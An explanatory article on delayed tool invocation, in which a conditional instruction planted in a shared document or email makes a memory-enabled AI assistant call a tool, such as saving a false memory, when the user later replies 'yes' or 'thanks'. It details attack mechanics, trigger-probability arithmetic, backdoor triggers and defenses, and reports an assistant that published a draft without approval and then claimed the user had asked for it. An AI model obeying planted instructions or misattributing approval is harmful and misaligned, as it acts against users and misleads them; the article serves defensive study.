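# Trigger phrases and delayed tool invocation in AI assistants with memory

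## What delayed tool invocation is

Delayed tool invocation is an attack on AI assistants that can act for their users, for example by searching email, changing a calendar or saving a note for later. An attacker puts a conditional instruction into something the assistant will read, such as a shared document. The assistant reads the instruction but doesn't act on it until the user gives an ordinary reply, such as "yes" or "thanks", that meets the condition. It then does something the user never asked for. The American non-profit MITRE, which keeps public catalogues of attack techniques, has a separate entry for the method, *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*, which gives a specific keyword and the user's next message as example triggers.

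The term comes from Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who tried the technique on Google's assistant Bard (now Gemini) in November 2023 and described it in a 2024 post, *Google Gemini*, on the blog Embrace The Red. He wrote that planting instructions for later was already a familiar idea. He was interested in whether a planted instruction could make the assistant call a tool without the user knowingly authorising it.

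### How an assistant reads, acts and remembers

A language model writes each reply from its context, the text it is given for that reply: the developer's instructions, the earlier messages, any documents the assistant has retrieved and the results of its tools. The model itself retains nothing between replies, so when the user sends another message, the application gives it the earlier exchange again with the new message at the end. A turn is one user message and everything the assistant does before the next one. A session is one conversation, from its first message until the user closes it or starts a new one. Text that enters the context in one turn is usually still there in later turns of the same session.

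A tool is a function the assistant can call to read data or to act. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* explains that the model returns a structured request, and the developer's code runs the function and hands the output back. OpenAI's guide to function calling describes the same loop with a question about the weather in Paris. The application sends back the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's request and the temperature reading, and the model writes its answer from all of them. A tool's output therefore enters the context as more text, alongside the user's own words. Before running the function, the application can use a runtime guardrail to refuse the call or ask the user about it.

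Some assistants have more layers. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes Gemini as a main model that hands tasks to specialised agents for mail, calendar or home devices, each with a private context. But the agent's output goes back to the main model, so the title of a calendar entry can end up in the text from which the main model plans its next step.

Long-term memory is information that an assistant saves and can use in later sessions, and saving it can work through the same loop. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, when a developer switches on the memory feature, the model Claude checks a directory of memory files before it starts a task, writes what it learns to files there and reads them back in later conversations. Claude only requests these operations, and the developer's application carries them out. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT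 saves some memories because the user asks it to and others because the system picks them out as useful. It stores them apart from the chats, so a memory may remain after the user deletes the conversation it came from. From a security point of view, saving a memory is an action like sending an email, but its effect comes back in every later session that draws on the memory.

### Why a stranger's text can steer the assistant

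Much of what an assistant reads is untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or developer may have written, such as emails, web pages and shared files. An indirect prompt injection attack puts instructions in untrusted content that the assistant reads on the user's behalf. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides an instruction in his CV for the model to approve him.

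Databases have had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which a value typed into a web form runs as a command. Developers can fix this properly because a database can treat input as data whatever it contains. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent. It predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one stretch as an instruction and another as data. Developers can train a model to give instructions priority over anything in the data, or label outside text as data. These measures make an attack harder, but they don't give the model a built-in separation between instructions and data.

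An older name for this kind of problem is the confused deputy problem. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the programmer Norm Hardy told a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, but the same directory held the company's billing records. When one user chose the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write there. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which it was using for a given write.

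An assistant is in much the same position. The user has given it access to read their mail and write to their memory. Whoever wrote a shared document has no such access, but if the model follows a line in the document, the tool call runs with the user's permissions. Hardy's solution was to tie the permission to the reference, so that the compiler could write debugging output only through a file handle that its user was entitled to give it. David C is less hopeful about language models, which he calls "inherently confusable". He advises developers to limit what an injection could do, since they cannot rule one out.

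Rehberger calls the full sequence the AI Kill Chain. As the software developer Simon Willison describes it in *The Summer of Johann*, a prompt injection leads to a confused deputy, which enables automatic tool invocation, a tool call made without the user's approval. In the plain form of the attack, all of this happens within one turn. In delayed tool invocation, the user sends at least one more message between the injection and the call.

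### An example: Dana and the trade fair

Suppose Dana uses an assistant that can read her files and save memories. A colleague sends her a link to a shared document about a trade fair, and she asks for a summary. Someone outside her company has edited the document to add an instruction for the assistant. The assistant writes an accurate summary, but it also follows the instruction and includes a condition in the text that if Dana replies in agreement, it will save a memory that her company books all its travel through a particular agency, which is false. The summary ends by asking whether she would like the fair's opening hours. Dana, who has skimmed the summary, answers "yes". The assistant lists the opening hours, but it also calls its memory tool and saves the false claim about her company.

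The summary contains a planted instruction, which is an attacker's instruction that stays in context or long-term memory until its condition is met. Dana's "yes" is the trigger phrase. The save is the delayed tool invocation, because it happens one turn after the assistant reads the untrusted content.

The assistant doesn't open a document in the second turn. It works from Dana's request, the summary, the question and the word "yes", and the condition is now part of the assistant's own earlier message. Anthropic mentions a feature called context editing, which clears old tool results from the context in long conversations. An application that used it to clear the trade-fair document would presumably still keep the summary, including the condition.

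Users want assistants to act on things from earlier in the conversation, so the readiness to do so is not simply a defect. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests models for what psychologists call prospective memory. The user mentions something early on without asking for a reminder, a number of unrelated turns follow, and then an innocent message makes the early remark relevant. In one example, the user says they have arrived somewhere, and the model should remind them about the cello in the trunk of the car. Dana's conversation has the same structure, except that the condition in the summary came from a stranger with editing rights rather than from the user. A model that receives only one run of text cannot reliably distinguish the user's remark from the stranger's condition.

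### Three cases that are easy to confuse

The terms "delayed tool invocation", "memory poisoning" and "sleeper attack" overlap in meaning. It helps to distinguish them by where the planted instruction stays and what it leaves behind, because these determine where a defender has to look.

In a delayed action, the planted instruction stays in the current context and the trigger phrase sets off a tool call of any kind. In Rehberger's first test, for example, an instruction in an email caused Gemini to fetch a document from the user's Google Drive one turn later. Nassi and colleagues planted delayed instructions in calendar invitations and had Gemini operate devices in a home. If the user closes the session before anything triggers the instruction, it is normally lost.

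A delayed save is a narrower case, in which the instruction again stays only in the context but triggers a call to the memory tool. The result remains after the session ends, when the instruction is gone. Dana's case is a delayed save, as is the best-known demonstration against Gemini's memory, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. In that demonstration, a user's "yes" after the summary of an uploaded document caused Gemini to store invented personal details.

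A saved instruction goes into long-term memory and takes effect in a later session, once the assistant has loaded it back into the context. Nassi and colleagues give the example of a memory entry that would make Gemini always recommend a certain investment. Planting such an entry is memory poisoning, which means causing an assistant to save false information or an attacker's instruction. It is not delayed tool invocation, because a recommendation needs no tool. Planting an entry that caused the assistant to send an email in a later session would be both memory poisoning and delayed tool invocation.

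The boundary between context and memory is less clear in some products. Claude can search a user's past chats, and Anthropic notes that these searches appear as tool calls in the conversation. A search could in principle bring an instruction planted in an old chat back into the context, so for a defender it is effectively a saved instruction, even though nobody saved it as a memory.

*Memory poisoning in AI agents*, by the security consultant Christian Schneider (2026), conflates these cases. It introduces memory poisoning as instructions that survive across sessions and execute days or weeks later, then gives the Gemini demonstration as an example. In that demonstration, the instruction was carried out within a single chat, and a set of false facts survived. Someone relying on Schneider's introduction might search an assistant's saved memories for hidden commands and miss a plausible false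 detail about the user, which can be all that a delayed save leaves behind.

The blur is understandable, because a false fact can do damage long after the instruction is gone. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines h_t as the history of turn t (the paper's term is "interaction"), which consists of the user's message, the stored state, and the assistant's actions with their results. U(h_t) is 1 if the attacker's objective is achieved in that turn and 0 otherwise. In a sleeper attack, U(h_t) = 0 in the turn when the assistant reads the hostile text, and U(h_{t+k}) = 1 in a later turn t+k. The attacker's objective therefore determines when the attack succeeds. If the objective is a false entry in Dana's memory, the attack succeeds when she types "yes". If it is a booking with the wrong agency, her "yes" is only part of the planting, and the attack succeeds when she asks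 the assistant to arrange a trip, perhaps weeks later. By then, no instruction is left to find, and the assistant books the trip she asked for with the wrong agency.

Li and colleagues also measured how far a model's resistance in one storage location carries over to another, running seven models on 1,896 test cases with simulated tools. DeepSeek-R1 carried out the attacker's objective in 74.1% of runs when a planted instruction stayed in the session's context, and in 21.6% when it passed through the memory module. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, with 0.0% and 35.2%. Resisting delayed instructions within a session is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist saved ones. The trigger came in the next turn, so the memory figures measure the reuse of saved text; the team examined survival into a new session separately. False facts were more effective than planted instructions. Averaged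 over the seven models, they led to the attacker's objective in 68.9% of runs through context and 40.7% through memory, compared with 27.0% and 32.4% for planted instructions.

### Triggers trained into a model

Research on backdoors also uses the word "trigger", but in a different sense. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed during a conversation. The model behaves normally until its input meets a hidden condition. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor that could look like delayed tool invocation from the outside, because it can also stay inactive at first and act in a later turn. The attacker chooses a set T of turn numbers, and an activation function g_T(t) equals 1 when the current turn t is in T and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the user's message is worded. A combined version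 fires only if the message also meets a condition on its content, which makes it even more like a trigger phrase.

Dana's attacker didn't change the model. The condition was in the text, so an investigator with the full session log could find it, and a new session with nothing saved would be free of it. A backdoor is part of the model, so it leaves no such line in the log and is present in every assistant that a company builds on that model. Planting one requires access to the model's training or weights, whereas Dana's attacker needed only editing rights to one document. Replacing the model removes a backdoor but would do little for Dana, because her assistant would still read strangers' documents with her permissions and her saved memories would still contain the sentence about the travel agency.

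## Deciding whether a "yes" authorises an action

When Dana typed "yes" after the summary, she was agreeing only to see the fair's opening hours, but her reply also triggered the saving of a memory about a travel agency. A safeguard that accepts any "yes" as approval would allow both actions.

### Where "yes" gets its meaning

Linguists call "yes" and "no" response particles or polarity particles. According to *Polarity particle responses as a window onto the interpretation of questions* (Roelofsen and Farkas, 2014), these words are anaphoric, which means that, like the pronoun "she", they depend for their meaning on an antecedent earlier in the conversation. "Yes" in reply to "Did Amy leave?" means that Amy left, but it makes no sense in reply to "Who left?", because that question contains no complete statement to accept or reject.

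*Propositional discourse referents and anaphora in dialogue* (Krifka, 2025) starts from the same idea and also explains what a "yes" lets the speakers do next. Suppose someone asks whether there is a hotel near the hall. After a "yes", they can ask "Is it expensive?", but after a "no" there is no hotel for "it" to refer to. When a speaker says "yes", whatever they accept therefore becomes part of the rest of the conversation, in words that someone else chose.

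Even between two honest people, a bare "yes" can be unclear. Roelofsen and Farkas give the example "Does he speak English, or French?", asked in a tone that allows for neither. "Yes" confirms that he speaks one of them, but not which. Answers to negative questions are harder to interpret. Roelofsen and Farkas review an experiment by Kramer and Rawlins in which people read a background story, a question and a one-word answer, then judged whether the answer was true. The judgements were as expected for positive questions but divided for negative ones, such as "Did John not take his vacation?" People more often took both "yes" and "no" to confirm that he hadn't taken it.

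An assistant can easily ask a question that "yes" doesn't clearly answer. If it asks "Shall I book the train or the flight?" and the user types "yes", any booking it makes is a guess about which one the user wants.

A planted condition specifies what will happen if the user types a certain word, whatever the user means by it, so it doesn't depend on an ambiguous reply. The trigger words in Embrace The Red's demonstration included "no". *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot in which the assistant asked whether its summary had been helpful, and either a positive or a negative reply met the condition. If the model had been working out what the user agreed to, a "no" would have stopped it. The reply works more like a password than an answer, so even "thanks" can trigger the action, although it doesn't agree to anything.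 Ambiguity still helps the attacker, since a bare "yes" contains nothing that contradicts the attacker's reading of it.

### How the model misreads the reply

Applications mark each stretch of the context with a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool, and developers train models to rank instructions by role. This ranking is the instruction hierarchy. *IHDec* (2026) ranks the parts of the context as follows, with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) first and ≻ meaning "takes precedence over":

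Sys(S) ≻ User(U) ≻ Asst(A) ≻ Data(D)

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) has nearly the same order, with conversation history in third place and tool output last.

In Dana's first turn, the stranger's line arrives as tool output, at the bottom of the ranking. If the model treated it only as material to summarise, the attack would end there, but the model copies the condition into its summary. The condition is now part of an assistant message, one rank higher, and the role label doesn't show that it came from the document. Then Dana types "yes", which is a user message and ranks above both. The model rereads the whole sequence, finds a condition in its own earlier message and a user reply that meets it, and requests the memory call as though Dana had asked for it.

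The hierarchy doesn't clearly forbid this. Under the rule in *IHDec*, the model must override a lower-ranking instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Dana had said nothing about memories, so there was no explicit conflict.

A more useful question is whether the stranger's line was an instruction. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that says "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is a legitimate command if the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, but it is content to report if the user has asked for a summary. Dana had asked for a summary, so the condition was content. The assistant should have kept treating it as content after repeating it, because the label on the summary shows only that the assistant wrote it.

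### Whether models track who said what

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only what the tags changed. They then ran it on text from 200 real conversations. Across four models, it rated user-style text under a tool tag as 76–88% user and never more than 20% tool, so the wording affected its rating more than the tag did.

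This confusion also correlated with the agent's behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% for the injected commands that the probe scored as least like a user's to 70% for those it scored as most like a user's. The four probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

These findings help to explain why the model obeys the document in the first turn, when a stranger's text sounds like a request. They explain less about the second turn, because by then the labels are accurate. The assistant did write the summary, and Dana did type "yes". A model that identified every role correctly could still make the mistake, since a role shows who produced a message but not where its content came from.

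Many models can't identify their own messages when asked. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues at the University of Sydney placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message and asked 25 open-weight models (models whose weights are public) who had written it. Seven recognised the text in assistant messages as their own. Six represented those messages differently internally but didn't use the difference when asked, and the other twelve did neither. One of the better models, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others.

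The team also edited the internal difference directly, and removing it eliminated the recognition in all seven set-ups they tried. The edits also changed how some models played a guessing game where the right move depended on who had written a message, even though nobody had asked them about authorship. So a mistake about who wrote something can change what a model does.

Either kind of model is a risk for Dana. One that can't recognise its own messages might mistake the condition for something she had said, while one that can would correctly attribute the condition to itself but might then act on it more readily, because models are meant to trust and continue their own output. Dana needs a model that traces the condition past the summary to the document. That is hard even for software built to trace sources. *Tokengeist* (2026), a paper on finding the source of a model's answer in a long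 conversation, warns that such methods can stop too early, at a nearby summary.

Training improves how models rank their instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced a training dataset for this purpose. The accompanying paper, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), reports that the dataset raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Smaller models start much lower. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Qwen3-8B correctly handled about 4% of conflicts between instructions in tool-use tasks when it answered directly, 27% when it reasoned first and 39% after training. After the same training, it scored 84% when the instructions agreed.

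These scores are only indirect evidence about delayed triggers, because they measure how a model resolves a conflict between sources, and Dana's "yes" doesn't openly conflict with anything. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) leaves multi-turn testing to future work, partly because someone first has to define correct behaviour when the user's goals and the stored information change between turns.

Even without an attacker, assistants sometimes mistake their own words for the user's approval. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding assistant to preview a draft article and list its five worst typos. The assistant listed them, wrote itself a message saying that the typos were intentional and that it should publish, and then published the draft. When he asked about it, the assistant insisted that he had written the message. His follow-up, *Claude mixes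 up who said what* (2026), includes another user's example, in which the assistant asked itself whether to commit its work and treated its own question as approval.

These reports are informal, and the cause of the behaviour is disputed. Dwyer first blamed the surrounding software for labelling the model's internal messages as the user's, but others then reported similar behaviour with other models and interfaces. If the software was at fault, training the model better wouldn't fix the problem.

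### Four conditions for consent

A short reply authorises an action when four conditions hold:

1. The assistant proposed a specific action.
2. The user saw the proposal and understood it.
3. The proposal served the user's task.
4. The reply referred to that proposal.

Suppose Dana asks for help preparing for the fair, and the assistant replies only, "Shall I add the fair to your calendar for 14 to 16 May?" She answers "yes". The question names one action and its details, it's short enough that she has almost certainly read it, and a calendar entry is a normal part of preparing for an event. Her "yes" can't refer to anything else in the message, so the assistant can go ahead.

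In the original conversation, her "yes" to the opening hours also meets all four conditions, but the memory save does not. The summary described a specific action, but as a rule about what would happen rather than a question about whether she wanted it. She had skimmed the text. Summarising a document about a trade fair doesn't require a record of how her company books travel. Her "yes" answered the question about opening hours, and would have done so even if she had read the rule.

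Whether the user saw and understood the proposal is the hardest of the four for an application to check. Chang and colleagues suggest that it could check whether a particular view of the content shows the text and, separately, whether a reader with a given language and technical background could understand it. The condition in Dana's summary could pass both checks, and she would still have missed it. A developer therefore has to make the proposal hard to overlook, for example with a confirmation screen that names the action.

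The requirement that the proposal serve the user's task is the easiest to dispute, because people change their minds during a conversation. If the assistant plainly asks Dana whether it should remember that she prefers aisle seats, and she agrees, it would be pedantic to call her consent invalid because she had only asked for a summary. The requirement matters most when the assistant has read untrusted content. An unrelated proposal may then serve whoever wrote that content, and a one-word reply is too little evidence that the user authorised the action.

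It also misses attacks that stay on the subject. Chang and colleagues describe a planted instruction that causes an invoice summary to show a lower total than the invoice itself. Similarly, a hostile document could lead the assistant to offer Dana a calendar entry with the wrong date for the fair. If she read, understood and agreed to the offer, all four conditions would hold. Her consent would be real but based on false information, so an application also needs some way to check the details of an action.

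How the assistant asks mostly determines whether a "yes" clearly refers to the proposal. One positive question about one action leaves little doubt, but an either-or question, a negative question or two offers in the same message call for a follow-up. The user can help by naming what they accept, as in "Yes, the opening hours", which is clear to any human reader. However, a planted condition would remain in the context, and a model that reacts to the word "yes" alone might still act on it.

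### Why attackers choose common words

A planted instruction that stays only in the context has a limited number of turns in which to work, so an attacker benefits from a word that the user is likely to type soon. Let p be the probability that the user's message in any one turn contains the trigger. The probability that it doesn't is 1 − p, and if the turns are independent, the probability that it is missing from all of n turns is (1 − p)^n. The probability that it appears at least once is therefore

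P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.2 and n = 5, this comes to 67%. An unusual phrase with p = 0.01 would appear within five turns about 5% of the time. These values of p are illustrative and weren't measured in real conversations.

A leading question raises p, the chance of a "yes", in the next turn. If the assistant's summary ends with "Would you like the opening hours?", p might be 0.7 instead of 0.2. With the other four turns unchanged, the chance of at least one "yes" becomes 1 − 0.3 × 0.8^4, or about 88%. If "no" is also a trigger, either answer will set off the action.

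A user's turns are probably not independent, because people have habits. Suppose that half of users type the trigger with a probability of 0.4 in each turn and the other half never type it. The average is still 0.2, but the chance that a randomly chosen user types it within five turns falls to 46%. For a user in the first half, the chance is 92%, so an average over all users can greatly understate the risk to some of them.

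The formula also gives only the chance that the trigger appears, which is higher than the chance that the attack works. Let q be the probability that the model carries out the planted instruction when the trigger appears. If the outcome of each appearance is independent, p × q replaces p in the formula. With q = 0.5, the result falls from 67% to 41%. A model that refuses half the time removes less than half of the risk, because the condition is still in the context when the user next types the word.

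Common trigger words also help the attacker because the user doesn't have to do anything unusual. In their risk assessment of Gemini, Nassi and colleagues scored each attack from 0 to 3 on how little the user had to do. An attack scores 3 if it needs no interaction, 2 if a frequent interaction sets it off, and 1 if it needs a rare one. A "yes" or "thanks" in the middle of a conversation surely counts as frequent.

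### What makes a trigger fail

The attack fails if the session ends or every copy of the planted instruction leaves the context before the user types the trigger. Both conditions limit n, the number of turns the attacker gets.

The model may also refuse, either by treating the planted line as content rather than an instruction when it first reads the document, or by recognising in the later turn that the user never asked for the action. Refusing in the first turn is more useful because it can keep the condition out of the summary, whereas a model that refuses in a later turn has to do so every time the trigger comes up.

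Finally, the user may notice the condition. Dana could have read it in the summary and closed the chat without replying. Embrace The Red predicts that spotting such an instruction will become harder as models handle longer contexts, because it is easier to miss in a long response. Gemini also displayed a clear notice when it saved a memory, with a link to the saved entries. Such a notice appears after the tool has run, so the user can still delete a false memory but can't recall a sent email.

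## How safeguards that check one turn miss an action in the next

The application runs the tools, so it can refuse a call based on its own records instead of relying on the model to interpret Dana's "yes" correctly. Whether this would keep the false sentence about the travel agency out of her memory depends on which facts the application records and how long it keeps them.

### Dana's two turns, step by step

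An application could fill in this table without interpreting any text, provided it knows which sources are untrusted.

| Step | Has the assistant read untrusted content this turn? | Is that content, or text based on it, in the context? | Who spoke last? | Which tool does the model request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1: Dana asks for a summary | No | No | Dana | Open the document |
| Turn 1: the document's text arrives | Yes | Yes | The document tool | None |
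| Turn 1: the assistant writes the summary, including the condition, and offers the opening hours | Yes | Yes | The assistant | None |
| Turn 2: Dana answers "yes" | No | Yes | Dana | Save a memory |

The stranger's text is still available to the model in the second turn, but the record of what the assistant has read this turn resets when Dana sends a new message. If the document had contained an instruction to save the memory immediately, the request would have come while the record still showed that the assistant had read the stranger's text. The condition delays the request until after the record has reset.

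### Two rules that differ in one case

Let S mean that the requested tool is sensitive, R that the assistant has read untrusted content in the current turn, and C that the context contains untrusted content or text based on it. With ∧ for "and", the two rules are:

Same-turn rule: block the call if S ∧ R

Whole-context rule: block the call, or ask the user, if S ∧ C

For a sensitive tool, S is true and the rules give these results:

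| R | C | Same-turn rule | Whole-context rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Block | Block or ask | The document tells the assistant to save a memory at once |
| False | True | Allow | Block or ask | Dana's "yes" triggers the save |
| False | False | Allow | Allow | In a new session, Dana asks the assistant to remember that she likes aisle seats |

In an ordinary assistant, the model reads a document by having it in the context, so any untrusted content it reads in the current turn is also in the context. The whole-context rule therefore catches everything that the same-turn rule catches. The two rules differ only when a sensitive request comes in a later turn while the untrusted content is still in the context, which is the situation that delayed tool invocation creates.

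Embrace The Red inferred a same-turn rule from the behaviour of Google's assistant in 2023. While processing an attacker's content, the assistant would call its tools for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the tool that opened the user's mail and documents. It did call that tool one turn later. A same-turn rule needs only the tool's name and a record of what the assistant has read since the user's last message, so it can't take into account why the model is making the request.

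Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a formal version of the whole-context rule. Each message carries a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. The operation ⊔ combines two labels, and the result is U if either of them is U. Dana's request is T and the document is U. The summary is also U, because the model wrote it with the document in its context, and her "yes" is T. The label for the whole conversation is therefore:

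T ⊔ U ⊔ U ⊔ T = U

A consequential call, such as saving a memory, requires a T, so the application refuses it. Dana's second message can't change this, because adding a T never removes a U.

If the application asks the user instead of refusing, the question should come from the application, because a question from the model could result from the planted instruction. OpenAI's documentation on guardrails describes a suitable mechanism. The software pauses before the tool runs, the application approves or rejects the pending call, and the same run resumes. The approval isn't a new user turn, so a "yes" that Dana typed in the chat would not approve the call by itself.

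### What has to count as untrusted

If the application clears the trade-fair document from the context, the condition remains in the summary. A whole-context rule that looked only for the document would then set C to false and allow the save. The rule needs a provenance label, which is a record of a text's source kept outside the model. Anything the model writes from that text must carry the same label. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies this principle by treating a summary of an untrusted email as untrusted.

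Searching the context for the document's own words wouldn't be enough. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that models paraphrase, summarise and translate an attacker's text, and that the text can affect which tool a model chooses without appearing in the request. The cautious solution is to treat everything the model writes after reading the document as untrusted. Costa and colleagues do this, but they mention a more permissive method that works out which messages influenced a response and bases its label only on those. Dana's memory save would still be untrusted under that method, because it depends on the condition in the summary.

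A developer can avoid most of this tracking by applying the rule to the whole session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties of an agent: it can process untrustworthy inputs, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three in one session should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Dana's assistant has all three because it reads shared documents, can access her files and saves memories. It would need her approval to save a memory in the second turn, just as in the first.

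### The case for the narrower rule

Suppose Dana reads the summary and types "Add the fair to my calendar", then "Email the dates to Tom", then "Remember that I'm going". She wants all three actions, but a whole-context rule that treats all three tools as sensitive would interrupt or refuse her each time. The same-turn rule would allow all three, and it would still stop the assistant from obeying a document that told it to act at once.

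If an assistant reads a document in turn 2 of a 20-turn session, and a quarter of the 18 later turns contain a legitimate request for a sensitive tool, the whole-context rule adds 18 × 0.25 = 4.5 interruptions. If one such session in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, users will see about 45,000 unnecessary prompts for every session with an attack. These figures are only illustrative, but someone who has approved every prompt for months will probably approve the harmful one too. InfoQ (2026) reports that repeated confirmations in long sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code led to approval fatigue, and Meta cautions that users may confirm warnings blindly.

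Published tests don't show how much more the wider rule reduces task completion than the narrower one does. Costa and colleagues ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With no attack under way, enforcing their policies cut the share of banking tasks that a basic assistant completed from 98.8% to 37.5%. But each task is a single request, and R and C are the same within a single turn, so a same-turn rule would presumably have lowered it about as much. Girrens and Wang split the AgentDojo tasks into two to five turns and found that strict checks lowered their system's success rate from 62.5% to 35.3%, but they didn't test a same-turn rule.

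Travel tasks were an exception in the tests by Costa and colleagues. The basic assistant completed 70% of them without the policies and 73% with them, because many travel tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked. This suggests a developer should shorten the list of sensitive tools before shortening how long the rule applies. Dana's assistant could add events to her own calendar without asking, since she can delete them, but still apply the whole-context rule to sending email and saving memories.

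### Why separate agents don't close the gap

Gemini's specialised agents keep their contexts private, and Nassi and colleagues add that only the main model, which coordinates them, can start one. If Dana's assistant worked this way, the document agent couldn't start the agent that saves memories, and the memory agent would never read the document. But the document agent would have to return the summary Dana wants, and the summary would include the condition. The main model would then have the condition in its own context, and would start the memory agent when Dana typed "yes".

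Isolation can also make a whole-context rule fail. If the application records only the outside content that the coordinating model reads directly, it will miss content that arrives through another agent's output and set C to false. The application has to copy the provenance label to that output, just as it has to copy the label from a document to its summary.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which one part of the program reads the untrusted data in isolation and returns a labelled result that the rest of the program can pass on without opening. Dana's application could then show her the summary without the coordinating model reading it, so the condition would not be in that model's context when she replied. But the context would also lack the question about opening hours, so the model could not interpret her "yes". It would have to send the reply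 back to the isolated agent or ask her what she meant.

Costa and colleagues let the coordinating model read an isolated model's answer to a question about the document, provided the answer is yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. A yes or no is too short to hold a planted instruction, but a hostile document could still cause the isolated model to give the wrong answer.

### What other checks can observe

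An input classifier examines incoming text for planted instructions. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google combines such classifiers with markers around untrusted data. According to InfoQ, Claude Code's auto mode inspects files, command results and web responses before they enter the context. In Dana's case, a classifier like this would be most likely to catch the condition in the first turn, when it arrives. It could not check her reply or the memory call then, because neither would exist yet. If it missed the condition, the only new input in the second turn would be the word "yes".

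The developer also has to put the classifier in the right place. In OpenAI's software, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and tool guardrails run only on the tools the developer has attached them to. A guardrail on Dana's messages could therefore leave the document unchecked.

Even in the right place, a classifier judges what a text contains, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that unsafe behaviour can come from a text's influence rather than its content alone. A document that falsely stated that Dana's company uses a certain travel agency would contain no instruction to detect. Nassi and colleagues suggest testing for influence by simulating the session without the outside data and, if the outcome differs, asking the user to confirm the action. In Dana's second turn, the simulation would have to leave out both the document and the summary. The simulated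 assistant would then not save the memory, so the application would ask Dana to confirm the save. It would also ask her to confirm a calendar entry she had requested, because the simulated assistant wouldn't know the dates without the document.

A check on conversational fit runs later, when the model requests a tool, and tests whether the request makes sense after the latest exchange. In SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), a researcher outside Google inferred by trial and error that Gemini probably compares the user's last message with its own last output in this way. Dana's memory save should fail such a check, because it doesn't follow from a question about opening hours. But the condition is also part of the assistant's last message, so a check that gave the condition the same weight as the question might accept the save.

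A better check would still test only coherence, meaning whether the assistant had proposed an action and whether the user's reply referred to it. Those are two of the four conditions for consent. The check would not cover what Dana had read or heard, or what she thought she was agreeing to. SafeBreach showed that a conversation could pass the check when the user had not understood the proposal. Google says it has since addressed those cases.

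The check is difficult partly because it relies on a message the assistant wrote after reading the hostile document. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, without Claude's own text or the tools' outputs. In Dana's case, it would receive her request for a summary, the call that opened the document, her "yes" and the call to save a sentence about a travel agency. The condition couldn't influence the classifier, which wouldn't receive it, but the classifier also wouldn't receive the question Dana answered. It would have the same evidence if the assistant had openly offered to save that sentence and Dana had agreed, so it must either refuse both saves or allow both.

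A check on memory writes can examine the proposed entry, but nothing in the wording of Dana's entry shows that it is false or came from a stranger. It contains no instruction, and a travel assistant might reasonably remember which agency a company uses. Nassi and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't depend on the wording and stops Gemini from updating its saved information after a tool has brought in outside data. If "after" means only the rest of the turn, this is a same-turn rule for one tool, and the false entry can still be saved when Dana says "yes" in a later turn. If it means for as long as the data or anything based on it stays in the context, the rule blocks the false entry but also Dana's own request to remember that she is going to the fair.

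## What the public reports show and how serious the risk is

Most of the public evidence on delayed tool invocation comes from researchers trying to get past a same-turn check that Google's assistant has had since at least November 2023. Fewer reports cover Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and some of the details are second-hand. In nearly all the reports, researchers attacked their own accounts, so the results show what was possible at a particular time, not how often such attacks happen to other people.

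### Gemini from 2023 to early 2025

Rehberger's first report, from February 2024, covered the Workspace Extension, the tool that gave Gemini access to a user's email and documents. The attack entered through an email, and the user's next request triggered it, whatever that request was. Gemini then displayed the text of a document from the user's Drive in the chat.

Only the document's owner could see that text. To steal it, an attacker would also have needed a way to get it out of the chat, and Google had already blocked one that used images in Gemini's replies. Embrace The Red therefore described the impact as limited, but warned that it would be high if someone found another way to get data out or if Google added tools that could write data as well as read it. Rehberger had told Google about the problem in November 2023. By the time he published, Google had confirmed that it was tracking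 the issue, but he didn't know what it planned to do.

A year later, Gemini had a tool that saved memories for paying subscribers, and Rehberger tested whether an uploaded document could make it save false ones. After he replied to Gemini's summary of the document, Gemini saved that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. When he asked it his age, it answered 102.

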